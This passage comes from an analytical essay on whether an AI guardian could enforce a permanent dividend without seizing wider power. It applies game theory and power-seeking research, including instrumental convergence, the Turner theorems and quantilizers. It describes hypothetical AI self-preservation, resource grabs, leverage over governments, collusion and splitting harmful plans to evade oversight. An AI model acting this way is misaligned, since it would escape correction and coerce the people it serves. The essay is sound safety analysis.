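This argument gives little reason to trust a guardian of the dividend, because the guardian exists to resist the government itself. After a coup, an army still has to face the foreign enemy, whereas the guardian would have removed the main threat to the payment. If T is zero, the general stays loyal only if a coup's chance of success is no greater than b + c, which is 55 per cent with the values above. A guardian able to defeat the government nine times out of ten would stay loyal only if b + c were at least 0.9, so taking power would have to bring it large losses or give it almost nothing it lacked. A foreign enemy could give the guardian some reason to stay loyal, but only if the guardian feared that enemy too.

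The ruler's methods of control do not carry over well either. She sets the army's budget and can choose to have no general, whereas a permanent guardian keeps its strength whatever anyone later thinks of it. McMahon and Slantchev also find that she does best with the most skilled general available and a limited budget, because she pays for resources but not for skill. This approach would fail with an AI system skilled enough to acquire its own resources.

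They make the simplifying assumption that military resources are equally useful against the enemy and against the ruler, while admitting that submarines and fighter jets may be of little use in a coup. Specialised weapons like these could let an army fight the enemy without helping it overthrow the ruler. A guardian would be harder to limit in this way, because it would face the same opponent whether it was defending the payment or seizing power.

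### Slack and waivers in a worked example

As before, a threat works if p × L, the chance that the guardian acts times the loss it threatens, exceeds the government's gain from defaulting. In this illustrative example, default would save the government $3 trillion in the worst year the designers plan for, perhaps one of war or financial collapse, and $1 trillion in an ordinary year. If p is 0.8, the guardian has to threaten a loss of slightly more than $3.75 trillion to prevent default in the worst year, since 0.8 × 3.75 = 3. In an ordinary year, the expected loss is still about $3 trillion, which leaves about $2 trillion of slack.

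The guardian can use this slack by adding a condition. Suppose it demands both the dividend and control of the electricity grid, which the government values at $1.5 trillion, and threatens the same loss if it does not get both. Defying it would cost the government an expected $3 trillion and obeying would cost $2.5 trillion, so the government obeys. The government would accept any extra demand that cost it less than $2 trillion, and the guardian could make a new one every ordinary year.

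This assumes the government believes the extra threat. If it sees only a one in five chance that the guardian would fight over the grid, the threat is worth 0.2 × $3.75 trillion, or $750 billion. The government would then pay the dividend and keep the grid.

It is hard to design an enforcer without excess power, because a threat large enough to secure payment in the worst year is larger than necessary in every other year. An enforcer that collected the money itself would need threats less. In the early twentieth century, for example, American officials ran the Dominican Republic's customs houses and paid the country's creditors from the receipts.

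In the worst year there is no slack, but a guardian that is free to waive the punishment can still demand other concessions in return for letting the government default. The government would make concessions worth up to $3 trillion for that permission.

| | Government's gain from default | Slack | Most it would give for a waiver | Slack plus waiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year | $1 trillion | $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $3 trillion |
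| Worst year | $3 trillion | none | $3 trillion | $3 trillion |

The last column is p × L, so it is the same in both years. A guardian that can add demands and waive the dividend has $3 trillion of leverage every year, and only its mandate restricts that leverage to enforcing the payment. Matching the threat exactly to the payment would remove the slack, but the guardian could still waive the dividend.

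A guardian that cared only about the dividend would have no use for most concessions. But it might give up one year's payment for weapons or legal powers that made later payments safer, and it could do so without its aims being corrupted. Whether a single goal would lead an AI system to seek power in this way is a separate question.

Slack can also make the original threat less effective. States usually threaten much weaker adversaries, yet the threats often fail. The political scientist Todd Sechser tries to explain this in *Goliath's Curse* (2010). A state that gives in may acquire a reputation for doing so. The challenger could offer side payments or demand less to make up for this, but it needs to know how much the target values its reputation, and Sechser argues that military strength makes such information problems worse. The Belfer Center's *Commitment Problems and Compellent Threats*,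 a notice of his earlier research, instead emphasises that major powers cannot commit themselves to future restraint, so weaker states may resist even moderate demands for fear of what will follow.

In the example, the government considers how much paying reduces its risk of suffering the loss. If it sees a one in ten chance that the guardian will inflict the loss even when the government pays, the effective threat is (0.8 − 0.1) × $3.75 trillion, or about $2.6 trillion, and the government defaults in the worst year. The guardian could restore the threat by raising L to about $4.3 trillion, but the extra strength might make its promises of restraint harder to believe.

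### Fixing the trigger

The guardian can make these trades because it chooses when to punish. Suppose instead that the loss follows automatically if the payment fails to arrive, and cannot happen otherwise. The guardian could not attach a second demand, because refusing it would have no consequence, and it could not sell a waiver. Deterrence would also improve. With p close to 1, a threatened loss of just over $3 trillion would be enough, and a government that paid would know it was safe.

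If the mechanism had a 2 per cent chance each year of mistaking a banking failure for a default, the expected damage would be $60 billion a year. Much of any loss would fall on the citizens the dividend is meant to support. A penalty proportional to the missing sum would limit the harm from small mistakes and reduce the threat in ordinary years to roughly what was needed to secure the payment.

A government that could not pay during an invasion would still suffer the penalty on top of the war, and nobody would have the authority to excuse it. The designers could write exceptions in advance, but a government could try to create the conditions for one. They could let a panel grant exceptions, but the panel could sell them. Anyone with the power to amend the trigger could similarly sell amendments.

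A fixed trigger also gives outsiders leverage. A hacker, bank or foreign state that could block the payment could threaten to set off the penalty, and the government might pay them to leave the system alone. The rule would have to distinguish a government that refuses to pay from one that someone else has prevented from paying. Making that distinction, like spotting a disguised repeal, requires the kind of judgement that the trigger was supposed to replace.

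An automatic trigger controls only the machinery connected to it. If the guardian could also use the same weapons at its own discretion, it would keep all the leverage shown in the table, regardless of the rule on missed payments.

### When a promise of restraint is credible

A guardian that must keep some discretion can promise not to abuse it. In these models, the promise is credible if the guardian would lose more than it gained by breaking it. The loss might come from repeated dealings with the same government, the withdrawal of help the guardian needs, or punishment by outsiders.

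Repeated dealings can make a permanent guardian's promises credible, but only if breaking its word would leave it worse off in the long run. Suppose that it could take $2 trillion once by misusing its slack, and that everyone would then stop cooperating with it. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, it would keep its promise if their cooperation were worth at least $100 billion a year to it. If it could instead take $2 trillion every year without anyone's cooperation, that cooperation would have to be worth at least $2 trillion a year.

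*The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (Myerson 2008) describes a leader who needs captains to win power and to defeat later challengers, who arrive at random. He promises to pay the captains after the victory, but by then he would prefer to keep the money. An absolute leader deals with each captain separately. A captain he cheats can leave but cannot warn the others, so the leader can credibly promise pay only to a limited number.

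The ruler does better by bringing the captains together in a court, where they learn how he treats each of them. If he cheats one, all of them stop trusting him, and the next challenger defeats him. The captains support him because they have this power to bring him down. He pays them as long as ruling with their help is worth more to him than keeping all the revenue until the next challenger arrives. If no challenger could ever arrive, he would not need captains and would have no reason to pay them.

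Myerson's result applies directly to the guardian, because a completely secure guardian would have no reason to keep its word. If it relied on engineers, soldiers and power suppliers as well as its own machines, it would have something like a court, provided that these people could see what it was doing and jointly refuse to help. Several AI systems could in principle judge one another's conduct, as the captains do, but copies with the same flaw might all approve the same abuse.

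That leaves outside punishment. In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997), Weingast treats the defence of rights as a problem of coordination among citizens. One citizen cannot stop an official who exceeds his powers, but many acting together might. Each abuse harms some more than others, so without some organisation they find it hard to agree on when to act. Officials respect the limits on their power when doing so is in their own interest.

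A mandate confined to one payment draws a clearer line than most constitutions do, so citizens should find it easier to respond together if the guardian crosses it. The guardian could still divide them by offering some a larger dividend, or extract concessions from ministers without the public noticing. Citizens would also need a way to hurt the guardian or switch it off, and a government that wanted to stop the dividend would try to seize that switch. Designers could require several independent bodies, at home and abroad, to agree before anyone used the switch. This would make it harder for a government to capture, but also slower to use against a guardian that was abusing its power.

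## Would an AI with one goal seek general power?

Unlike the rulers and generals in those models, an AI guardian might not want wealth or office for itself. Its designers could try to give it the single goal of ensuring the dividend arrives on time. The best-known argument that such an agent would still have reason to seek wider power is instrumental convergence, the thesis that many different goals give an agent reason to seek the same means, such as resources and control.

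### Modest goals and immodest means

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), Omohundro argued that an AI system with a harmless goal can still do harm. He described several "drives", or tendencies that an advanced system will have unless its designers counteract them. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) is a robot that cares only about chess. It has a reason to resist being switched off, because it could then play no more chess. It also has a reason to copy itself onto other machines and to take resources that would help it play. Omohundro doubted that barriers would hold. If its makers gave a capable agent a revulsion against rewriting its own code, it might build a second system to do the work instead.

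Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) gave the thesis its name and its usual wording. It holds that some things would make an agent more likely to reach its goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom lists survival, keeping one's present goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. He avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People file tax returns without any urge to, because failing to file would get in the way of other things they want.

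All five would help an AI that guards the dividend. It cannot protect the payment after a government has switched it off or reprogrammed it to drop that goal. Better reasoning would help it recognise a disguised repeal, and better technology and more resources could give it spare data centres, a second banking network and stronger defences.

A guardian that has paid everyone the full dividend has nothing left to pay, but it could still seek more power. Bostrom gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use more resources to check repeatedly that it counted correctly. Each check adds less than the one before, but if checking has no downside for the agent and it has no better use for its resources, it will keep checking and keep acquiring resources to do so. Similarly, the dividend limits how much money the guardian has to send, but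 more control can always make it a little more certain that the money will arrive.

Bostrom argued that whether an agent seeks general power depends on its situation. An agent that has no easy way to expand, or that competes with others of similar strength, may not find expansion worthwhile. A guardian surrounded by strong rivals might therefore show restraint for as long as they stayed strong. Bostrom warned against relying on this restraint, because an agent that cooperates only when cooperation serves its goal will stop once something else serves it better.

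The guardian might also acquire goals beyond its original one. Omohundro and Bostrom both expect agents to protect their goals from change, except when a change would make their commitments credible. In Omohundro's version of this exception, which he credits to Carl Shulman, an agent adds a desire for retribution to its goals and lets its opponents see this, so that they believe its threats. A guardian would have the same reason to become vengeful if the government doubted its threats. In Bostrom's version, an agent makes keeping its promises a goal in its own right and lets others verify the change. This could make a guardian's commitment to restrain itself credible, provided that it gained something from being trusted and that outsiders could inspect its goals.

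### What Turner and colleagues proved

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized part of the thesis in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They model the world as a Markov decision process with a finite number of states. At each step, the agent sees its current state and chooses an action, which determines the next state or the probability of each possible next state. A reward function R gives each state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns the most reward over time, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1.

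They define the power an agent has in state s as its average ability to achieve goals from there:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ) ÷ γ × the average, over possible reward functions R, of [V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V\* is the largest total reward that an agent starting in s can earn. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for being in s, and the factor in front keeps power finite for very patient agents. Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever has a power of 1/2, while one that can choose which of two states to stay in has a power of 2/3, because the larger of two such numbers averages 2/3.

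To say what "most" goals favour, Turner and colleagues take a reward function and shuffle its numbers among the states in every possible way. Their main theorem concerns agents that maximise average reward over an endless future. Let D and D′ be two sets of long-run outcomes, meaning patterns of states that the agent could settle into. Suppose that D contains a copy of D′, so that swapping the labels on some states would turn D′ into part of D. Suppose also that the outcomes in D and D′ share no states with the other outcomes that could be best for the agent. Then, for every reward function R:

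number of shuffles of R for which D is optimal and D′ is not ≥ number for which D′ is optimal and D is not

Designers usually represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can never leave. An agent that stays on can usually reach many other outcomes, so most possible reward functions favour avoiding shutdown. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) illustrate this in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* with three possible endings for Pac-Man: a ghost kills him, he reaches a cherry, or he reaches an apple. Of the six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these endings, four give the highest value to an ending in which he survives.

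The theorem assumes that the agent behaves optimally in a finite world it can observe completely. It also requires a symmetry between sets of outcomes, which messy environments may lack, and gives every shuffle equal weight, although designers do not choose goals by shuffling. Turner and colleagues acknowledge these limits and say that they have not proved that superintelligent AI will seek power. They only conjecture that the tendency to avoid shutdown extends to gathering resources at other agents' expense.

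They also show that gaining power can be a detour, so the result is not true by definition. In one of their examples, a route with a power of 3/4 is best for only a third of random reward functions, and a route with a power of 2/3 is best for the rest. The more powerful route gives access to an extra outcome, but an agent that does not want that outcome does better by going straight to the one it wants.

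Turner and Tadepalli later dropped the assumption of optimal behaviour. Their version depends instead on whether changing an agent's settings can redirect its choices. If every setting that leads it to choose A has n distinct rearrangements that lead it to choose B, then at least n times as many settings lead to B as to A. This covers many imperfect decision-makers, but not one that takes the same action whatever its settings. Software that can only release a fixed sum on a fixed date is one of these exceptions, so the result is no reason to expect it to seek power.

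These counts are most useful when nobody knows an agent's goal. If a guardian's designers have succeeded, they know its goal and can see without the counts that switching it off would endanger the payment. The counts become more relevant if training has accidentally produced a different goal. Turner and Tadepalli note that reward changes how a trained system behaves but doesn't ensure that the system will pursue reward in new situations. An AI rewarded for punctual payments therefore might not have punctual payments as its goal.

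### Which kind of power?

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends a limited version of the thesis in a more general setting. An agent faces a sequence of choices and chance events that ends in one of at least three outcomes. It maximises expected utility, which is the sum of the values it gives the outcomes, each weighted by the outcome's probability. To represent ignorance about the agent's goals, Tarsney draws these values at random without favouring any outcome in advance. An agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over the outcomes.

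If one position offers everything another does and more, a random agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the better position widens the agent's range in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent will almost certainly choose it and will accept a small risk of a bad outcome to get there. Survival fits this pattern, since an agent that survives can usually do nothing and get the same outcome as if it had been destroyed.

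Most real choices give up one ability to gain another, and for these Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will tend to choose. With four outcomes, for example, an agent might have to choose between being able to rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely, and being able to raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that hates one outcome and likes the rest equally prefers the first ability, which gives it an expected utility of 1 rather than 5/6, but an agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it 1/2 rather than 1/3.

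A guardian of the dividend seems closer to the agent that hates one outcome. It can accept almost any tax system, school curriculum or foreign policy under which the payment arrives, so it would mainly want the power to block decisions. This is somewhat reassuring, because it would have no reason to impose a curriculum of its own. But many government decisions can threaten a payment, and a guardian that could block all of them would have a veto over much of public life.

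Tarsney's limits matter less if an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, which would let it bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Almost every goal favours having such power, unless the agent already expects to do very well without it or would have to give up too much to get it. In a world of many strong competitors, the thesis may predict little. The dominant institution that Finnveden and colleagues describe would have a good chance of near-absolute power from the start, whereas a guardian that held a fund while several armed states watched it would face many strong competitors.

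Tarsney concedes much to the sceptics. He does not argue that real AI systems will have anything like random goals, and he thinks it unclear whether alignment, making AI want what people want it to want, will prove hard. An agent might also dislike seeking power in itself, strongly enough to turn down even a large gain. Nor does one agent's power always come at another's expense. If each person in a group of friends would accept anyone's choice of pizza, each has absolute power over the toppings. But a guardian's power over the dividend does come at the expense of a government that wants to stop it, because one can prevail only if the other cannot.

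### From useful to pursued

In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro complained that his nine-year-old nephew could follow the chess robot's reasoning while very smart people still argued against it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, does not dispute that power can be useful, but objects that Bostrom's definition conflates the claim that power would help agents with many different goals with the claim that many agents will pursue it. He says he could use more money but would not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

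Warnings of catastrophe depend on a still stronger claim, that agents will pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Many people want a salary, but few would rob a bank for money, and hardly any seek to rule the world. A common argument for the stronger claim is that training will leave AI systems with faulty goals. Thorstad accepts that some faults will arise and escape detection, but he doubts that they will be large enough to lead to this outcome. An AI that valued green tea slightly too highly would have a faulty goal but threaten nobody. Many of the known failures come from very simple systems, such as one that learned to collect keys when its trainers wanted it to open chests. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older language model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a search for a cancer cure, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

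His example shows that a language model can recognise an absurd reading of an instruction. A guardian with the same ability would know that nobody who asked for a dividend wanted it to seize the power grid. Bostrom would reply that understanding what people meant does not make an agent care about it, because he thinks almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. A polite refusal in a chat does little to settle this, and experiments are needed to find out what AI systems do with real authority.

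Thorstad argues that the theorem of Turner and colleagues supports a different premise from the one in dispute, because an agent that avoids being switched off is not thereby trying to disempower anyone. He also challenges the theorem's counting of states. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can enter but never leave. The theorem would then imply that most goals favour Dreamland, so designers could make AI safe by offering it. If a clever agent would instead see Dreamland as much the same as being switched off, then we can predict little about what it will do from the number of states.

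His last objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on shuffled versions of them. It isn't luck that a person would rather help an old woman across the road than rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible crimes creates many more shuffled versions of the person's values that would lead to crime, but it hardly makes the person more likely to commit one.

These are good objections to predicting an unknown agent's behaviour by counting goals, but they are less reassuring about a guardian of the dividend. Its designers want it to resist a government that would switch it off, so its job requires that much power-seeking. It would have no reason to choose Dreamland, because counting sheep would not get the dividend paid. A guardian could also exceed its mandate without causing anything close to the catastrophe Thorstad has in mind. If it took control of the banks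 or the tax office to protect the payment, it would fail the test of confinement, even if humanity as a whole kept its freedom.

In the bank robber comparison, Thorstad does not rob the bank because he has other values that count against robbery. A guardian that cared only about the dividend would have no such values, even though its single goal was supposed to keep it harmless. Designers could give it wider values, including respect for law and for elected governments. It would then have reasons to hold back, but it would also have opinions on schools, wars and taxes, and so more uses for any power it had.

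The philosopher Gallow, whom Tarsney and Thorstad both discuss, also doubts that rationality alone leads to power-seeking. According to Thorstad, Gallow finds that agents may tend to keep their options open, but argues that disempowering people might close off options by leaving the agent fewer people to deal with. A guardian that wanted nothing from people except that they receive a payment would have little use for the options that dealing with them provides.

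### A guardian that can keep halving the risk

Whether the guardian would seek general power can depend heavily on how designers write its goal, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that this year's payment has a 1 per cent chance of failing and that a failure would cost $1 trillion, so the expected loss is $10 billion. Suppose also that the guardian halves the remaining risk each time it expands its control, perhaps by taking over a bank, then the payments network, then the tax office. The nth expansion then reduces the expected loss by $10 billion ÷ 2ⁿ.

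| Expansions so far | Chance that payment fails | Gain from the latest expansion | Gain after a $2 billion charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | $5 billion | $3 billion |
| 2 | 0.25% | $2.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| 3 | 0.125% | $1.25 billion | −$0.75 billion |
| 10 | about 0.001% | about $10 million | about −$2 billion |

A guardian that is a pure maximiser, which cares only about avoiding failure and gives up nothing to expand, would keep expanding unless doing so endangered the payment. The tenth expansion is worth far less to it than the first, but still more than nothing, and it gives no weight to what citizens lose when it takes over another institution. After two expansions, for instance, a third would be a mistake only if it carried more than about a one in 800 chance of provoking an attack that stopped the money. This restraint depends on the strength of the guardian's opponents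 and would disappear if they weakened.

A guardian that must count a $2 billion cost for every expansion stops after two expansions, but only if the cost depends on how much control the guardian gains. If the cost applied to each separate act, the guardian could seize everything at once, remove nearly all of the $10 billion expected loss, and pay $2 billion. Measuring control in this way is the main difficulty for impact penalties, which are designs that penalize an AI for the changes it makes to the world.

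A third guardian has instructions to make the payment 99.5 per cent reliable. One expansion is enough, and the guardian may stop there, but two or ten would satisfy the instruction just as well. If it picks at random among the plans that reach the target, and most of those plans involve more control than it needs, it will probably take more than it needs. Quantilizers, which choose at random from the better plans in a set that people consider ordinary, are one attempt to deal with this. The guardian may also be unsure whether it has reached 99.5 per cent. If it wants to be as certain of this as possible, it is in the same position as the agent that keeps recounting its paperclips.

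### How much depends on the word "guarantee"

The argument that an AI with one goal would expand its power without limit is strong if guaranteeing a payment means making failure as unlikely as possible. In that case, the argument assumes only that the AI takes its instructions literally and loses nothing by expanding. It doesn't depend on a faulty goal or a theorem about random goals. The argument is much weaker if the guarantee is a promise to take certain listed steps when a payment is late. An AI whose only goal is to carry out those steps correctly has much less reason to take over the tax office, though it still has some reason to avoid being switched off before it can act.

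Even a moderate target is demanding if it must be met permanently. If the chance of failure is 0.5 per cent each year, independently of other years, there is about a 39 per cent chance that at least one payment in a century will fail. To make the whole century 99.5 per cent reliable, the guardian in the example would need eight expansions instead of one. The charge also limits expansion less if each expansion lasts for ever and the guardian pays the $2 billion only once, because it will then compare that sum with the gains from every future year. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, it would stop after six expansions instead of two.

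To limit the guardian's power, the public could accept a less reliable dividend. This seems reasonable for failures that happen by chance, but a government that wants to stop the payment could deliberately exploit the tolerance for failure, just as it could exploit written exceptions to an automatic penalty. Designers who leave a gap to limit the guardian therefore need some other reason to expect that the government will not use it.

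## Designs meant to keep an AI guardian limited

If the public will not accept gaps in the guarantee, designers need another way to stop a guardian from gaining more control than enforcing the payment requires. The most hopeful view is that a sufficiently capable AI system would leave everything else alone because it had no desire to interfere.

### The quiet enforcer

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, such as a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. He suggests that people might hardly notice such a machine in their daily lives. It could be just a "subtle enforcer of certain background conditions", such as security, and leave the rest to them. A guaranteed dividend could be one of those conditions.

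Bostrom warns against assuming that the machine would behave like a large human bureaucracy, which tends to be rigid, to micromanage and to expand its powers. Officials often gain pay and status when their department grows, and an AI with no use for either would lack that motive. But instrumental convergence could still give it a reason to expand. Bostrom claims only that some singletons might lack these bureaucratic habits, and accepts that others might have them.

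The quiet enforcer could easily defeat a government. A singleton, as Bostrom defines it, can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its territory, such as taxation. Only its disposition would therefore confine its power to a narrow purpose, and if that disposition were wrong, little could correct it. Bostrom points out that other states may overtake or invade a badly run state, that its people may emigrate, and that foreign examples may inspire reform. A bad singleton would face none of these pressures. A guardian within one country would still face them, unless it decided that foreign rivals endangered the payment.

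### Goertzel's AI Nanny

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, proposed a temporary guardian for the whole planet. It would keep dangerous technologies under control while people worked out how to create far more advanced AI safely. The "AI Nanny" would be somewhat more intelligent than people. It would have access to worldwide surveillance and control a massive force of robots, with connections to factories, cars and buildings. Its built-in goals would include several limits:

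- a strong inhibition against changing those goals
- a strong inhibition against rapidly changing its own intelligence
- a strong inhibition against actions whose results a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew in advance
- a duty to listen to thoughtful people who think it may be misreading its goals
- a duty to hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years

The Nanny's tasks would be broad. It would help to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and it would block any technology that threatened its ability to carry out its other goals.

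Goertzel argued that power corrupts people because of human psychology, which need not apply to a machine built to pursue fixed goals. He thought Omohundro's arguments about AI drives applied mainly to systems competing with rough equals, and the Nanny would have none. But without equals, it would also lack the restraint that, in Bostrom's later view, strong rivals can impose. A guardian of the dividend would in any case have the government as an opponent. Goertzel openly acknowledged the risk of mistakes, and wrote only "Oops" in reply to the possibility that somebody might notice a fatal flaw soon after launch.

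*LINK* (Althaus, 2011) brought the proposal to LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. The commenter jimrandomh thought that capping an AI's intelligence was probably a good safeguard during development and testing, but argued that a capped AI with full control of the world would present most of the same difficulties as an uncapped one. Another commenter, Oscar Cunningham, remarked that anyone with all those robots would need only mildly intelligent systems to do a lot of good. Such systems must also be enough to do a lot of harm, because most of the Nanny's power would come from the machines it controlled.

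The commenter jimrandomh also found loopholes in the limits. Whether people object to an action depends on how it is presented. The Nanny could divide an objectionable plan into innocent-looking pieces or act in ways too complicated for people to follow, and people might come to trust it so much that they objected to nothing. If it listened to corrections, it could also accept bad ones. Its goals could drift even if it never altered itself, because the world would change, along with the definitions it used to interpret it. A guardian would have this problem with words such as "citizen", "dollar" and "payment", which may mean something different in a century.

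Two of the Nanny's limits would weaken a guarantee. A guardian that must not act against a strong majority would have the same weakness as one that a vote can overrule. The duty to hand over power conflicts with a payment meant to last for ever, and the successor would need to be trusted as much as the original. Temporary powers also tend to stay in place. Richard Kennaway, another commenter, pointed out that Britain's income tax, introduced as a temporary measure in 1842, still expires and is renewed every year. Goertzel suggested launching the Nanny for another couple of hundred years if people had not solved the hard problems by the deadline.

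### Narrow training and restricted actions

Bostrom and Goertzel both give the machine overwhelming power and rely on its goals to restrain it. An alternative is to build a guardian that lacks general power. Such a guardian must still be able to defeat a government that refuses to pay, a requirement most AI systems never face.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, divide agency into intelligence (the ability to acquire and use knowledge), affordances (the actions open to a system) and goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others). They argue that the loss of control they fear requires all three, so removing any one would prevent most of the danger. Their main proposal is a "Scientist AI" that estimates probabilities and has no goals. It could advise on whether a new tax amounted to a default, but it would not enforce anything.

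They also discuss narrow agents, which do have goals. Developers can train such a system on limited data for a single task, or distil it from a more general system by training a smaller model to copy part of what the larger one does. They can then restrict its actions to its own field, such as driving a car or operating a laboratory robot. A Scientist AI could estimate the probability that each proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if the estimate exceeded a set threshold. Bengio and colleagues say that the checking system must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, because otherwise the agent might find a way round it.

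A narrow guardian might know only the list of recipients, the accounts and the payment rules. It could send money, record a missed payment and perhaps freeze one specified account. This could work well if the money already passed through a channel that the government did not control, as with the tax stamps that a foreign bank once sold for the benefit of Honduras's creditors. It would fail if the government acted outside that channel by cutting off the guardian's electricity, ordering banks to refuse its transfers, or taxing the dividend back. The designers could counter each of these moves by giving the guardian its own power station, a second banking network and the power to veto taxes. There would be a good reason for each addition, but a guardian with all of them would no longer be narrow.

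The check for harm is also a problem because a guardian enforces payment by threatening harm. The designers would have to allow the harm needed for enforcement while blocking other harm, and a government could make the two hard to separate. If it kept hospital funds in the account the guardian was entitled to freeze, the checking system might block the freeze. Bengio and colleagues want their system to be able to reject an action even if it is dangerous under only some plausible readings of the safety rules. This caution makes sense for most AI agents, but it would let a government stop a guardian from enforcing payment by creating enough doubt about whether the rules allowed it.

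Designers could instead divide the work among several narrow systems, with one holding the fund, another running the payment network and a third protecting the data centres. Bengio and colleagues warn that narrow AI systems could collude. The division would protect the public only if the systems could not easily act together, but they would have to do so to defeat a government.

Another restriction limits how far ahead the system plans. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes myopic training, in which trainers never adjust an AI based on results that come after a certain time, so the AI has no incentive to develop elaborate long-term schemes. The paper cites experiments by Farquhar and colleagues in which myopic training, combined with approval from an overseer, prevented language-model agents from learning to cheat over several steps.

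A guardian that considered only this month's payment would have little reason to take over the tax office to protect payments due in ten years. It would also have little reason to punish a past default, since punishment has an immediate downside and protects only later payments, so a government that understood this could default safely. The trainers could reward the guardian for punishing defaults, but this would give it something like the taste for retribution that Omohundro described. If an overseer had to approve each step, the government could pressure the overseer.

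### Choosing at random from ordinary plans

A quantilizer limits how aggressively an AI system chooses its actions without reducing its abilities. Jessica Taylor developed the idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation that studies AI risk, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her work. The designers start with a base distribution, a set of actions weighted, for example, by how likely a person would be to take each one. The AI ranks these actions by how well it expects them to serve its goal, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one at random according to the original weights. If q is 1, it imitates people. As q approaches 0, it gets closer to choosing the best action that a person might conceivably take.

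The choice of q limits how often the AI can do something unusual. In Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, the rule for any action a is:

Q(a) ≤ D(a) ÷ q

D(a) is the probability of the action in the base distribution, and Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer chooses it. Several actions may tie at the cut-off, and a definition in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) deals with this by sharing the remaining probability among them in proportion to their original weights. If unintended effects can only be harmful, a limit on their cost follows:

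expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ expected cost of the base distribution ÷ q

If ordinary officials would cause $1 million of unintended damage on average and q is 0.01, the quantilizer causes at most $100 million on average, though a single decision could still cause far more.

The limit is weaker if ordinary actions also have good effects that the goal leaves out, because these can offset harms in the average. Suppose the unmeasured effects of officials' actions still average a net cost of $1 million, but an action can have an unmeasured benefit of up to $1 million. By Carey's formula, the limit rises from $100 million to $199 million. If unmeasured benefits can be of any size, quantilization no longer guarantees any limit.

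Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading rewards. A car that had to climb out of a valley received rewards for moving right, a hopping robot received them for leaning forward, and a pinball player could run up its score by trapping the ball between two bumpers. In all three, systems that simply maximised the reward gamed it and did badly at the real task, and quantilizers did better. Compared with plain imitation of human players, a quantilizer with q at 0.01 did much better at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task where the theory offered a guarantee.

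A guardian's behaviour would depend heavily on the base distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilization to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it, and raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. Designers could not copy officials who had successfully guaranteed a dividend against their own government, because there is no record of any. They could use the behaviour of treasury clerks, debt collectors or generals, but each would produce a very different guardian.

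MIRI notes that a quantilizer can avoid handing its decisions to a more dangerous maximiser if such delegation is very unlikely under the base distribution. That protection would disappear if officials delegated most of their work to AI, because delegation would then be ordinary.

Repetition also weakens the protection, and Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose an official would try to seize the banking system in one decision in a million. With q at 0.01, the quantilizer would try this in at most one decision in 10,000. If it chooses afresh every month, the chance of at least one attempt in a century could be as high as 11 per cent. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions and shows that computers can find the resulting policy efficiently. The designers would still need a trustworthy base distribution for a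 long conflict with an opponent that adapts.

The same formula that limits harm also limits enforcement. If officials would come up with a plan that defeats a resisting government only once in 1,000 attempts, a quantilizer with q at 0.01 will choose such a plan at most 10 per cent of the time. In the earlier example, the guardian had an 80 per cent chance of acting and had to threaten a loss of about $3.75 trillion in the worst year. At 10 per cent, it would have to threaten more than $30 trillion, which would require a much larger weapon. Lowering q to 0.001 would allow the guardian to choose a winning plan every time, but would raise the limit on average damage from $100 million to $1 billion.

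This illustrates a general objection to weaker optimisation. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* argues that it would greatly reduce performance, because it restricts all of an agent's planning and execution, and does not expect the added safety to justify the loss. Taylor had suggested a partial answer that MIRI calls "targeted impact", which requires a system to have a low impact only in certain areas. A guardian could then act forcefully towards the treasury while having little effect on courts, schools and elections. But the treasury pays for all three, so pressure on it would affect them too.

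### Charging the guardian for gaining power

The $2 billion charge on the guardian that keeps halving its risk would work only if designers could measure how much control each expansion brought. Turner, who worked on the theorem about power-seeking, also helped to develop one of the best-known measures, called attainable utility preservation. It judges an action by how much it changes the agent's ability to achieve a set of other goals:

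score of an action = its reward − λ × the average, over the other goals, of |what the agent could attain after the action − what it could attain after doing nothing|

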